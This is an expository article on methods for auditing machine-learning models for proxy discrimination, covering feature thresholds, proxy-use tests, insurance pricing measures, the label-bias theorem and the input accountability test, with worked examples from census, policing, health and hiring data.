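Country of birth shows the advantage of examining each value separately. Asian and Pacific Islander people make up 3.1% of the data, which gives a threshold of 37.9%. They account for 97.5% of the people born in China, 94.6% of those born in the Philippines and 82.1% of those born in India, so the test flagged all three. Mutual information ranked the United States above these countries, although only 1% of people born there belong to the group. This happened because the measure counts evidence both for and against membership, and the US category covers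 about 90% of the dataset.

Sharma's paper also describes a way to adjust flagged features so that they reveal less about the group but keep some of their predictive value.

### Small regions and repeated tests

The results depend on how finely the auditor divides a feature. If one region contains everybody, κ̂ equals the group's share of the population, but if each region contains one person, κ̂ is always 100%.

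Suppose a group makes up 20% of 10,000 people, and a feature is unrelated to membership. If each region has five people, a region passes the 82.6% threshold only when all five belong to the group. The chance of this is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, for any one region, but across 2,000 regions the chance of at least one false alarm is 47%. With ten regions of 1,000 people each, that chance is practically zero. But large regions can hide a small cluster of group members. If 100 group members share a region with 900 other people, 20% of whom also belong to the group, the group's share of the region is only 28%.

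To allow for chance, Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious estimate of the group's share of each region instead of the observed share. If s of the n people in a region belong to the group, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(s + ½, n − s + ½) distribution, which describes the plausible values of the true share. In the Adult data, 25 of the 30 people born in Hong Kong were Asian or Pacific Islander, so the observed share was 83.3%, but the cautious estimate was 70.1%.

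Sharma also left out countries where fewer than 30 people in the data were born. This excluded Laos, although all 23 people born there were Asian or Pacific Islander and the cautious estimate was above the threshold. Weerts and colleagues doubted whether 23 people were enough to establish a link. A minimum size prevents some false alarms, but it can leave out small communities whose members are easy to identify.

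Taking the maximum over many regions makes a false flag more likely, because the 5% margin applies to each region separately. If 20 independent regions all have true shares just below the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Testing more features, groups and combinations adds to the risk. An auditor can use a stricter margin for each comparison, or check whether the flagged regions still pass in data not used in the search.

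### Choosing a threshold

Sharma leaves the choice of the threshold B to the organisation and uses 19 only as an illustration, but 19 is a demanding standard. In the divided city, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to live in the north. That ratio is below 19, so the test would not flag the postcode, even though the postcode was enough to give the two areas different scores when true need was equal. The test would also miss each of the 100 weak features that together separated two groups with an AUC of 0.92. It covers only simple proxies, as Sharma acknowledges, so it can supplement a classifier trained on all the features but can't replace it.

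For a rare group, the same value of B can flag a feature even when most people who have it are outside the group. The census category "other" race makes up 0.8% of the Adult data, which gives a threshold of 13.7%. The test flagged the Dominican Republic because 20.4% of people born there were in this category. This is reasonable if the concern is that a model will treat a region differently because it contains unusually many members of a group, but a fixed threshold may be more suitable if the concern is that a model can work out an individual's race.

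In Sharma's second dataset, the choice of B determines whether education counts as a proxy for race. Among Californians without a high-school diploma, about 29% described their race as "some other race", compared with about 12% of everyone in the data. Education counts as a proxy for this group when B = 3, which sets the threshold at 28%, but not when B = 19, which sets it at 72%.

### Revealing features with a legitimate use

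Education also helped predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Removing it lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Lenders routinely use many features that both correlate with race and help predict repayment. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) lists income, credit score and debt as examples.

One response is to use accepted features as a reference. An auditor can work backwards from any κ̂ to the strength of evidence it represents:

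B = [κ̂ / (1 − κ̂)] × [(1 − π) / π]

Sharma suggests calculating this for credit scores and similar features, then using the results to choose the threshold or to sort features into low, medium and high risk. This makes decisions more consistent but bases the standard on current practice. If the accepted features cause harm, other features that reveal as much about the protected attribute will pass too.

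*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) cites another approach, a proposal to reject features that have "significant residual correlation with race or ethnicity" after accounting for the fundamental causes of credit risk. Income, for example, could pass this test if it were uncorrelated with race among people with the same underlying risk. However, the proposal describes those causes as hidden, so an auditor has to estimate them from recorded variables that may themselves be biased.

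Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) found that some individual inputs could probably predict whether a borrower was 62 or older. Relman Colfax didn't classify them as proxies, because it found no evidence that their value for predicting repayment came solely or largely from their correlation with age. That judgement requires repayment data, which a test of whether an input predicts age doesn't use.

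## Testing whether a trained model relies on a proxy

A model can take in a feature that reveals race without using the racial information in it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, illustrate this with a bank that decides on home loans. In a simplified version of their example, a city has four postcodes with equally many applicants. Everyone in W1 and W2 is White, and everyone in B1 and B2 is Black. Half the applicants in each postcode are keen on a loan and half have shown little interest. Here are three rules the bank might follow:

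| Rule | Who gets a loan | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Everyone in W1 and W2 | 100% | 0% |
| Unrelated | Everyone in W1 and B1 | 50% | 50% |
| Masked | Keen applicants in W1 and W2, and the less interested in B1 and B2 | 50% | 50% |

The postcode reveals race perfectly, so it has the same proxy capacity under all three rules. An auditor who compares approval rates will detect only the inferred rule. Yet the masked rule refuses every Black applicant who is keen on a loan and offers loans to those who will probably turn them down. To distinguish the masked rule from the unrelated one, the auditor has to find out how the model uses the postcode.

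### Measuring the parts of a model

Datta and colleagues define proxy use as a part of a model's computation that is both strongly associated with a protected attribute and influential on the output. A part can be one question in a decision tree, a whole branch, or a sum of several terms. The test has five steps:

1. Separate one part of the model from the rest.
2. Calculate that part's result for everyone in a dataset that records the protected attribute, Z, and measure how closely the results match Z.
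3. Replace each person's result with that of another random person, leave the rest of the model alone, and count how often the final decision changes.
4. Flag the part if its association is at least ε and its influence at least δ, two thresholds that the auditor chooses.
5. Repeat for every other part, then have a person judge whether each flagged use is justified.

The two measures are:

association = MI(part, Z) / H(part, Z)

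influence = P(the decision changes when the part's result comes from another random person)

MI is mutual information, and H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the two variables together. Association is 0 if the part and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

As a decision tree, the masked rule looks like this:

```
Is the postcode W1 or W2?
├── yes: Keen on a loan?  yes → approve   no → refuse
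└── no:  Keen on a loan?  yes → refuse    no → approve
```

The postcode question has an association of 1 with race. Its influence is 0.5, because another random applicant would give a different answer half the time, and a different answer always reverses the decision. The test therefore flags this question, even though approval rates are equal across races and the tree's final decision has an association of 0. The questions about interest also have an association of 0. Under the unrelated rule, the question "Is the postcode W1 or B1?" has the same influence as the postcode question here but no association with race, so the test doesn't flag it.

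Real associations are usually much lower. In the earlier example of the divided city, the answer to "north or south?" has an association of only 0.16 with group membership.

Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income from the Adult census data without the sex column. The tree split first on relationship, a feature whose categories include "husband" and "wife". This feature was associated with sex strongly enough, and influenced the tree's predictions enough, for the researchers to treat it as a problem.

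They also examined the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about an exam for firefighters. The whole rule had an association of 0.044 with race, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The researchers argue that combining the branches hid part of the racial difference. But with only 118 candidates, differences this small could be due to chance.

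The test requires the model's code and people's protected attributes. About 18,400 random pairs of people are enough to estimate the influence of one part of the model to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but the number of parts can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The researchers' software handled decision trees, random forests, linear models and rule lists, but not neural networks. It also misses cases in which many parts, each too weak to flag, have a large effect together.

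Another weakness is that the result depends on how the developer wrote the model. If the bank splits "Is the postcode W1 or W2?" into two questions, "Is it W1?" and, if not, "Is it W2?", every decision stays the same, but the highest association of any part falls from 1 to 0.21. Datta and colleagues accept this dependence because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs could satisfy four properties they considered reasonable. They assume that the developer isn't trying to evade the test.

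### Searching a linear model

A linear model has no obvious parts, because it adds up its terms and the order of addition makes no difference. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore count any weighted selection of the terms as a part, which they call a component. If the model is Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, a component is:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

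association = Cov(P, Z)² / [Var(P) × Var(Z)]

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Association here is the squared correlation. Influence is the component's variance divided by the whole model's, and it can exceed 1 if other terms cancel the component out.

An example shows why the weights can be fractions. Let N be random noise unrelated to Z but with the same variance, and suppose a model adds two terms, Z + N and −2N. The term Z + N has an association of 0.5 with Z, −2N has none, and their sum, Z − N, has 0.5. Adding only half of −2N to Z + N gives exactly Z. This component has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5, even though neither of the inputs nor the model's output is a perfect proxy.

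Nobody can try every set of fractions, so Yeom and colleagues treat the search as a geometry problem. They represent each variable as a vector whose length is its standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is the correlation between the variables. Components with an association of at least ε lie inside a pair of cones around Z, one for positive correlation and one for negative. The most influential proxy is the longest component inside either cone.

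Finding the longest arrow exactly can be intractable. The researchers replace its length with the combined lengths of its separate terms, which can't be shorter, and solve this problem:

maximise α₁ SD(β₁X₁) + … + αₙ SD(βₙXₙ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 and SD(P) ≤ s × Cov(P, Z) / [√ε × SD(Z)]

SD is the standard deviation, and s is 1 for the positive cone and −1 for the negative one. A problem with a linear objective and cone-shaped constraints is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly. The auditor squares the larger of the two maxima and divides by Var(Ŷ) to get an upper bound on the influence of any proxy. If the bound is below δ, the model has no proxy at those thresholds, but if it is above δ, the model may or may not have one. In the two-term example with ε = 1, the bound is 2.9 and the true influence is 0.5.

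US law allows some practices that disadvantage a group if there is a business necessity for them. To reflect this, the auditor can exempt one input. A proxy is then acceptable if it stops being a proxy once that input is removed, and if its association with Z is not much higher than the exempt input's own. Without this second condition, the exemption could allow a combination of inputs that reveals far more about race than the exempt input does.

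Yeom and colleagues tested the method on two law-enforcement datasets, and each search took less than a second. One dataset was Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which contains police scores for people's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. They didn't have the model that produced the scores, so they trained a linear model on its eight inputs to reproduce the scores of 290,085 people.

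| Minimum association with race | Greatest influence found |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |

Only weak proxies had much influence. When the researchers exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy had an association of 0.033 or more. This suggests that gang membership accounted for much of the proxy use, but doesn't show that police recorded it accurately. The researchers' linear model explained only about 80% of the variation in the scores, so the real model could contain proxies that theirs lacks.

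The other dataset covered 1,994 US communities. The researchers trained a model to predict violent crime from 90 social and economic inputs, none of which measured race directly. Here Z was the percentage of residents who were Black minus the percentage who were White. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with Z, but a combination of 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one input made little difference because related inputs could replace it.

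The researchers also report that the model amplified bias, since the association with Z was 0.48 for recorded crime and 0.65 for predicted crime. But some increase is normal because predictions leave out random variation in crime unrelated to race. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so the rest of the model cancelled most of its effect. Linear models often give large opposing weights to overlapping inputs, so a proxy like this may have little effect on the final predictions.

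### Why feature-importance scores can miss a proxy

Auditors who can't see inside a model often rely on feature-importance scores. They commonly calculate these by scrambling one feature's values and measuring how much the predictions worsen. The scores can mislead when features overlap. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) showed this with artificial data in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*. Three of their features, A, B and C, contained the same information because B was twice A and C was minus A. They compared a scrambling method with their own, which also removes a feature's information from all the other features. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same. The models chose between two classes, so 50% is no better than guessing.

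| Method and model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling, decision tree | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambling, support vector machine | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Removing the information everywhere, decision tree | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| Removing the information everywhere, support vector machine | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The decision tree used only A, so scrambling B or C had no effect. If A were postcode and B were race, race would get an importance score of zero even though the tree relied entirely on a feature carrying the same information. The support vector machine used all three features. Scrambling any one of them did limited damage because the model still had the other two, so each feature looked fairly unimportant.

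The same happened with a decision tree trained on the Adult data. Scrambling the sex column changed practically none of its predictions, but removing information about sex from all the features changed 13% of them. For race, scrambling the column again changed practically none, while removing the information from all the features changed 8%.

To remove the information, Adler and colleagues use a technique from the earlier work on disparate impact by Feldman and colleagues. Suppose the 90th percentile of weekly working hours is 60 for men and 50 for women. The auditor gives a person at the 90th percentile of either group the midpoint, 55, and does the same at every other percentile. Men and women then have the same distribution of hours, but people keep their rank within their own group. After treating every feature this way, the auditor runs the unchanged model on the altered data:

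indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

The audit requires only a dataset that includes the protected attribute and the ability to query the model. It produces one number for each attribute tested. On the researchers' five datasets, a full audit took between 13 seconds and just over three hours, including model training.

For inaccurate models, the drop in accuracy was too erratic to be useful. Counting how many of the model's predictions changed gave steadier results, and it also avoids relying on labels that may be biased.

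The method fails mainly because it alters one feature at a time. In the factory example, where only the combination of site and shift reveals a person's group, it would alter nothing and detect no influence. It can also detect influence where there is none. To hide race in the bank example, it would have to reassign half the applicants to postcodes in the other part of the city, and some of those reassignments could change the decision even under the unrelated rule.

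### Following causes instead of associations

A statistical association doesn't show why a feature and a protected attribute go together. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a causal diagram and describes two ways to judge it. A sceptical auditor objects to every path from the protected attribute to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, one whose influence the auditor accepts as fair. A decision with any objectionable path shows unresolved discrimination. A more permissive auditor accepts every path except those through a variable marked as a proxy, such as a person's name.

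Their example of a resolving variable is the choice of department in Berkeley admissions. The university admitted a lower share of women than of men overall, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher chance of admission. This clears the university only if the auditor accepts the choice of department as a fair reason for the difference.

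To test for proxy discrimination, the auditor imagines setting the proxy, P, to different values by intervention. The model passes if this makes no difference to the distribution of its predictions, R:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

The term "do" means changing P directly, which also changes anything that P causes. Suppose P measures how wealthy a neighbourhood is, and each extra unit raises a resident's credit score, X, by 2 points. A model that predicts R = X does not use P as an input, but it fails the test because raising P by one unit raises R by 2. A model that predicts R = X − 2P passes because the −2P term cancels the rise in X. The test of Yeom and colleagues could fail this second model, since −2P is an influential component that may be strongly associated with race.

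The test estimates the effect of the proxy on the prediction. Most of the work is in building a credible causal diagram and estimating the equations behind it. The auditor can't derive the diagram from the data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal diagrams can produce identical data and the same best predictor, even though only one of them contains unresolved discrimination. If the diagram wrongly leaves out the neighbourhood's effect on credit scores, for instance, the model that predicts R = X will pass the test.

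### Measures from insurance pricing

Insurers are supposed to charge riskier customers more, so a difference in average price between groups doesn't prove that a price relies on a proxy. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with features x in group d. An insurer that can't use d, but otherwise predicts claims as accurately as possible, will charge:

price(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

The sum covers every group. P(d | x) is the chance that a customer with features x belongs to group d, so the price includes a guess about the customer's group. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, consider a price free of proxy discrimination if it replaces this guess with fixed weights, the same for every customer:

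proxy-free price(x) = c + Σ v(d) × μ(x, d)

Here c is a constant, and the weights v(d) can't be negative or add up to more than 1. The measure, PD, is the part of the price's variation that no such formula can reproduce:

PD = smallest possible Var(price − proxy-free price) / Var(price)

In their example, a feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a customer's chance of belonging to group 1 equals X. Expected claims are 0.5 + X, plus 1 for members of group 1. The most accurate price that ignores the group is 0.5 + 2X, where half the effect of X comes from its use as a proxy for the group. A customer with X = 0.9 pays 2.3 instead of the 1.9 they would pay under the proxy-free price, 1 + X. The table compares these prices with a third, 3X, which has the same average. Its last column gives the share of price variation explained by differences between the groups' average prices.

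| Price | PD | Variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + X | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 + 2X | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3X | 4/9 | 1/3 |

Unlike the group comparison, the proxy discrimination measure (PD) can distinguish the three prices. Lindholm and colleagues found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group in real motor-insurance data, with ethnicity as the protected attribute.

Calculating PD requires prices and claims, and the protected attribute for at least some customers, but not the pricing formula. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, an earlier paper on the same problem, calls it "an apparent paradox" that insurers need the protected attribute to stop their models from inferring it. Calculating PD takes little computation once the auditor has estimated μ. Dividing it among the features with Shapley values takes far more, because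 they average each feature's contribution over all combinations of the others, and 20 features have more than a million combinations.

PD's weakness is that it counts any price variation unrelated to expected claims. If an insurer added a surcharge for people born on even-numbered days, PD would rise, even though birthdays have no connection to ethnicity.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, isolate the guess about the group more directly. They ask how a small change in a feature changes the price, and divide the answer into a direct effect on expected claims and a proxy effect. With two groups:

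proxy effect = change in P(group 1 | x) × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

The proxy effect is zero if the feature doesn't help predict the group, or if the two groups have the same expected claims. In the example above, a one-unit rise in X raises the chance of belonging to group 1 by 1, and the groups' claims differ by 1, so the proxy effect is 1 and the direct effect is the remaining 1. The birthday surcharge would have no proxy effect. The method gives a result for each customer without retraining the model, and it detected weak but systematic effects related to gender in two insurance datasets. Because it relies on smooth changes, the researchers had to convert categories such as vehicle type into continuous scales. Models that jump between values, such as decision trees, need a different version of the method.

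A simpler test compares two regressions. The auditor predicts prices from a suspect feature and the accepted risk factors, then adds the protected attribute and checks whether the suspect feature's coefficient changes. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) found that the usual significance formula exaggerates the uncertainty about this change because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. They tested quotes from 34 car insurers for one standard driver across 923 Illinois postcodes. The usual formula flagged no insurers. With the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 and exceeded their 10% threshold for 16. Huang and Hooker present these results as an illustration of the method because the data described postcodes, not individual customers, and insurers have disputed the measure of risk.

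Even with the correction, the test can miss a proxy if the regression fits the price too closely. In Lindholm and colleagues' example, the price is exactly 0.5 + 2X, so adding the group to the regression leaves the coefficient of X at 2 and the test finds no proxy. If the auditor ran the same regressions on customers' claims instead, the coefficient would fall from 2 to 1, showing that half the effect of X came from the group.

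## Deciding whether a feature adds information or copies the label's bias

An auditor who finds that a model relies on a revealing feature still has to decide whether the developer should remove it. A feature may improve predictions of the proxy label by helping the model reproduce the label's errors. Developers often keep every feature because they expect useful ones to improve predictions and the training algorithm to learn to ignore useless ones. This reasoning is sound for predicting the proxy label, but it can fail for the target outcome when a feature helps the model reproduce those errors.

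### Two people with the same arrest record

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, illustrates the problem by comparing two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Suppose both were arrested twice last year, and police make an arrest for half of all offences in the heavily policed area and a quarter in the other. Because behaviour varies from year to year, assume that each person's number of offences then moves halfway back towards an average of six, which is the same in both areas.

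| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Share of offences leading to arrest | 50% | 25% |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives the same score to two people with the same arrest record, including when one lives in a more heavily policed area. Adding the area improves the model's predictions of arrests, because the person in the heavily policed area will be arrested more often. But the model then rates that person as the greater risk, even though the other will commit more offences.

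### The theorem

Y\* is the target outcome, Y the proxy label and X the other features, as before. Let W be the feature in doubt. The short model predicts Y from X alone, and the long model predicts it from X and W. Both are as accurate as possible for Y:

short = E[Y | X]

long = E[Y | X, W]

E means the average. If error is the average squared difference between a model's prediction and Y\*, then:

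error of long − error of short = G − 2C

G = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, W)]

C = E[Cov(long, Y\* | X)]

G is how much W improves predictions of the proxy label, and it can't be negative. C measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher scores from the long model also have higher values of the target outcome, Y\*. If C is zero or negative, adding W makes predictions of Y\* worse, unless it leaves every prediction unchanged.

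If the label is accurate, C equals G and the difference is −G, so an extra feature can only help. The same is true if the label contains random errors unrelated to X and W. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that when the errors do depend on the features, linear regression gives biased estimates, and more data won't correct the bias.

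Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for models whose predictions are linear in W. The developer should drop W if, among people with the same X, it is uncorrelated with the target outcome or its correlations with the target outcome and the proxy label have opposite signs.

The formula implies that, even when the signs agree, W makes a linear model's predictions worse whenever W's association with Y\* is less than half as strong as its association with Y. Suppose that, among people with the same record, living in a heavily policed area raises the chance of re-arrest by 10 percentage points, so the long model adds 10 points for living there. If living there raises the chance of reoffending by 5 points, the long model overstates the difference by 5 points and the short model understates it by 5, so they do equally well. If the real difference is smaller, the short model is better.

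The theorem concerns average accuracy across everyone and doesn't include the protected attribute. Dropping a feature could therefore improve overall accuracy while making predictions worse for one group.

### Three tests

The first test used only synthetic data. Each simulated person had levels of offending and arrests in two periods, and lived in a neighbourhood with more or less policing. The researchers varied b, the strength of the link between neighbourhood and offending, and set the model's other three parameters to 0.4. The formulas in the paper's 2023 preprint give the typical errors below (root mean squared error). Giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 1.

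| b | Arrests, without neighbourhood | Arrests, with neighbourhood | Offending, without neighbourhood | Offending, with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Neighbourhood always improves predictions of arrests. But when it has little or no link with offending, the model that includes it predicts offending worse than giving everyone the same score would. A developer following the opposite-signs rule would drop neighbourhood only when b is below about 0.09, but including it does harm until b reaches about 0.38.

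The second test combined real and synthetic data. The researchers took 25,918 felony arrests of Black and White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The ages, past arrests, locations and re-arrests were real. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated it with this formula:

log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρW

W is 1 if the arrest took place in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if W is 0. If W is 1, the chance is 21% when ρ is −1 and 67% when ρ is 1. The researchers trained one model to predict re-arrest from age and past arrests, and another that also used location. The model without location had the higher AUC for simulated reoffending when ρ was negative, but the model with location did better when ρ was high enough.

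This test doesn't show whether the county's courts should use location, because the answer depends on ρ, which the researchers chose. ρ compares people with the same number of past arrests, so ρ = 0 doesn't mean that people offend equally often in both kinds of area. If they did, the example of the two people suggests that ρ would be negative.

The third test used the synthetic copy of the care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, in which costs stand in for health needs. The researchers trained two models to predict future costs. The long model had 150 features, including age, sex, race, current health and past spending. The short model had 128, all describing current health. They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The short model selected more of these high-need patients at every programme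 size, and also more Black patients.

Past spending probably explains part of this result. It helps predict future spending partly because people who struggle to get care one year often struggle the next, so including it as a feature reproduces the label's bias. But the researchers removed past spending and demographic features together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The measure of need also relied on diagnoses, which patients with poor access to care may lack.

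### When the target outcome is missing

An auditor can calculate W's correlation with the proxy label from the training data, but usually needs other data to calculate W's correlation with the target outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the target outcome for a small sample of people. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, the auditor can use it to test whether the long or the short model predicts the target outcome better.

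Without such a sample, the auditor has to make an assumption and see how far the answer depends on it:

1. Measure how much W changes the proxy label among people who are alike on the other features.
2. Halve that figure. For a linear model, this is the smallest real effect at which including W helps.
3. Use surveys, research or knowledge of how officials created the records to set a plausible range for the real effect.
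4. If the whole range is on one side of the break-even figure, keep or drop W accordingly. If the range includes the figure, the data can't settle the question.
5. For models that aren't linear, simulate the target outcome under several values in the range and compare the two models each time.

In the policing example, the break-even figure is 5 percentage points. An auditor who believes the real effect is between −3 and 2 points can recommend dropping the area feature without knowing the exact effect. The range has to apply to people with the same past arrests, which a survey of offending across whole neighbourhoods would not measure.

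*The Fragility of Fairness* offers a more general procedure for checking how such assumptions affect a fairness measure. The auditor draws a causal diagram of how the label departs from the truth, limits the size of the departure, and adds any other known facts. Software then finds the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure consistent with these inputs. The method requires only the protected attribute, the label and the model's predictions, so an auditor could run it on the long and short models in turn. Comparisons of selection rates held up best because they don't use the label. Measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were the most fragile.

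### Height, strength and the input accountability test

The theorem deals with accuracy, whereas the input accountability test checks whether a feature penalises members of a protected group who are just as qualified as everyone else. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2020) bases this test on US employment law.

Their main example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. The state rejected Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate who had studied correctional psychology, because she weighed too little. Together, the two minimums would exclude 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. Alabama argued that height and weight were related to the strength a guard needs, but it produced no evidence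 of this. The Court ruled against the requirements and pointed out that the state could test strength directly. (It allowed a separate rule that kept women out of jobs in close contact with prisoners in Alabama's maximum-security men's prisons.)

The input accountability test has four steps:

1. Choose a target that the law accepts as a legitimate reason for the decision, such as the strength the job requires.
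2. Using data on people whose target is known, such as current employees, predict the feature from the target.
3. Subtract the prediction from each person's actual value to get the remainder, the part of the feature that the target doesn't explain.
4. Test whether the remainder differs between protected groups. If it does, leave the feature out of the model.

In symbols:

feature = a + c × target + remainder

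remainder = d + e × group

The feature passes if e is zero. The test allows unequal results that come from real differences in the target. If men are stronger on average, more men than women may pass even a perfect strength exam.

*Algorithmic Accountability*, a working version of the article, illustrates this with six men and six women who apply to be guards. Strength runs from 0 to 100, and the job requires 60. The researchers compare a minimum height with a test of muscle mass:

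| Applicants | Meet the height rule | Pass the muscle test |
|---|---|---|
| Men with enough strength | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Women with enough strength | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Men without enough strength | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Women without enough strength | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

We can score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, then predict the result from strength with an ordinary linear regression. Bartlett and colleagues recommend logistic regression for yes-or-no features, but the linear version is easier to follow. For the height rule, the remainder (the actual result minus the prediction) averages 0.31 for men and −0.31 for women, so men pass more often than their strength explains. For the muscle test, both averages are within 0.03 of zero.

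Bartlett and colleagues call the muscle test unbiased because it wrongly rejects one man and one woman. But only four men and two women are strong enough, so the test wrongly rejects a quarter of the qualified men and half of the qualified women. If the regression uses only whether each applicant reaches 60, the remainder for the muscle test averages 0.11 for men and −0.11 for women. Twelve people are too few to support a conclusion about the test, but the example shows that the result can depend on how the auditor defines the target.

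The legal basis is also narrower than the statistical test. Alabama lost because it offered no evidence, and the Court didn't examine remainders. In a separate opinion, Justice Rehnquist wrote that other evidence could show that height and weight predict strength accurately enough. He also thought a state might justify the minimums by arguing that guards need to look strong.

### How the input accountability test can mislead

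The test's most serious weakness is that the target itself may be biased. If the measure of strength is wrong in a way that depends on gender, the regression counts the error as real strength, and the remainder may appear unrelated to gender. Bartlett and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other measures of the target. In the care-management study, for example, past spending might pass if the target were future costs, but would probably fail if the target were illness, because Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients. Comparing spending at the same level of illness is essentially the input accountability test, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe their own plot as very similar to it.

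Random error in the target can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a feature measures strength perfectly and men average 10 points more than women. If random error in the recorded strength scores reduces the slope of the regression from 1 to 0.8, the regression explains only 8 points of the gap. The other 2 points appear in the remainder, so a sound feature fails the test.

The test doesn't check whether an employer demands too much. If the prison required a strength of 80 and measured it perfectly, the exam would pass the test, even though it would reject both women who could do the job but only one of the four men. Auditors therefore have to examine the cut-off separately.

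A correlation of 0.01 between the remainder and gender would have little practical importance. With 1,000 records it would be far from statistically significant, but with 100,000 the p-value would be about 0.002. A company with a large dataset could therefore fail the test because of a correlation that a company with less data would probably miss, so the auditor should look at the size of the association as well as its p-value.

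Bartlett and colleagues designed the basic test for one feature at a time, but they suggest repeating it with more complex functions of the features. Site and shift would each pass the basic test on their own in the factory where only their combination reveals group membership.

They also considered an alternative to exclusion, which is to train the model with gender and then give everyone the same gender value when it makes predictions. They rejected it partly because US law restricts models that score men and women differently, and partly because it may barely reduce the bias. Gillis (2024) raises another objection to this kind of correction in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*. When many features are correlated with the protected attribute, models can divide its effect among them in different ways, so setting everyone's race or sex to the same value produces noticeably different disparities from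 one model to another.

### Checking the target or the inputs

The input accountability test and the theorem can give different results. Height helps to predict strength, so a developer concerned only with accuracy might keep it, but it fails the input accountability test because the part of height that strength doesn't explain still favours men. If policing varies between neighbourhoods but every racial group is spread evenly across them, neighbourhood would pass the input accountability test for race, yet it could still make predictions of offending less accurate. An auditor concerned about both accuracy and discrimination needs to run both tests.

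In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues advise organisations to concentrate on an algorithm's target instead of its inputs. They argue that an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses, while race and postcode may help an algorithm predict the right target.

The first half of this advice agrees with the theorem, since extra features can only improve the best possible predictions of an accurate label. But using them may still be unlawful, or they may fail the input accountability test.

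The second half is too strong. In the third test by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, both models predicted costs, but the one with fewer features identified more high-need patients and more Black patients. Cost was still a biased measure of need, but removing features changed how much harm that bias caused. The playbook's advice is still a good place to start when a better label exists, because replacing the label addresses the source of the bias. Without one, a developer may only be able to change the inputs.

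Removing one feature achieves little if the remaining features contain the same information. In the theorem's terms, if X already reveals the neighbourhood, G is close to zero and the long and short models make almost the same predictions.

Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that excluding protected attributes or their proxies gives lenders and regulators false confidence, because machine learning can recover the same information from other data. Limiting lenders to a short list of approved inputs could also shut out people whom newer data would show to be creditworthy. She wants regulators to test the prices and decisions that algorithms produce rather than inspect inputs. Bartlett and colleagues object that policies focused on outcomes may permit illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would reject.

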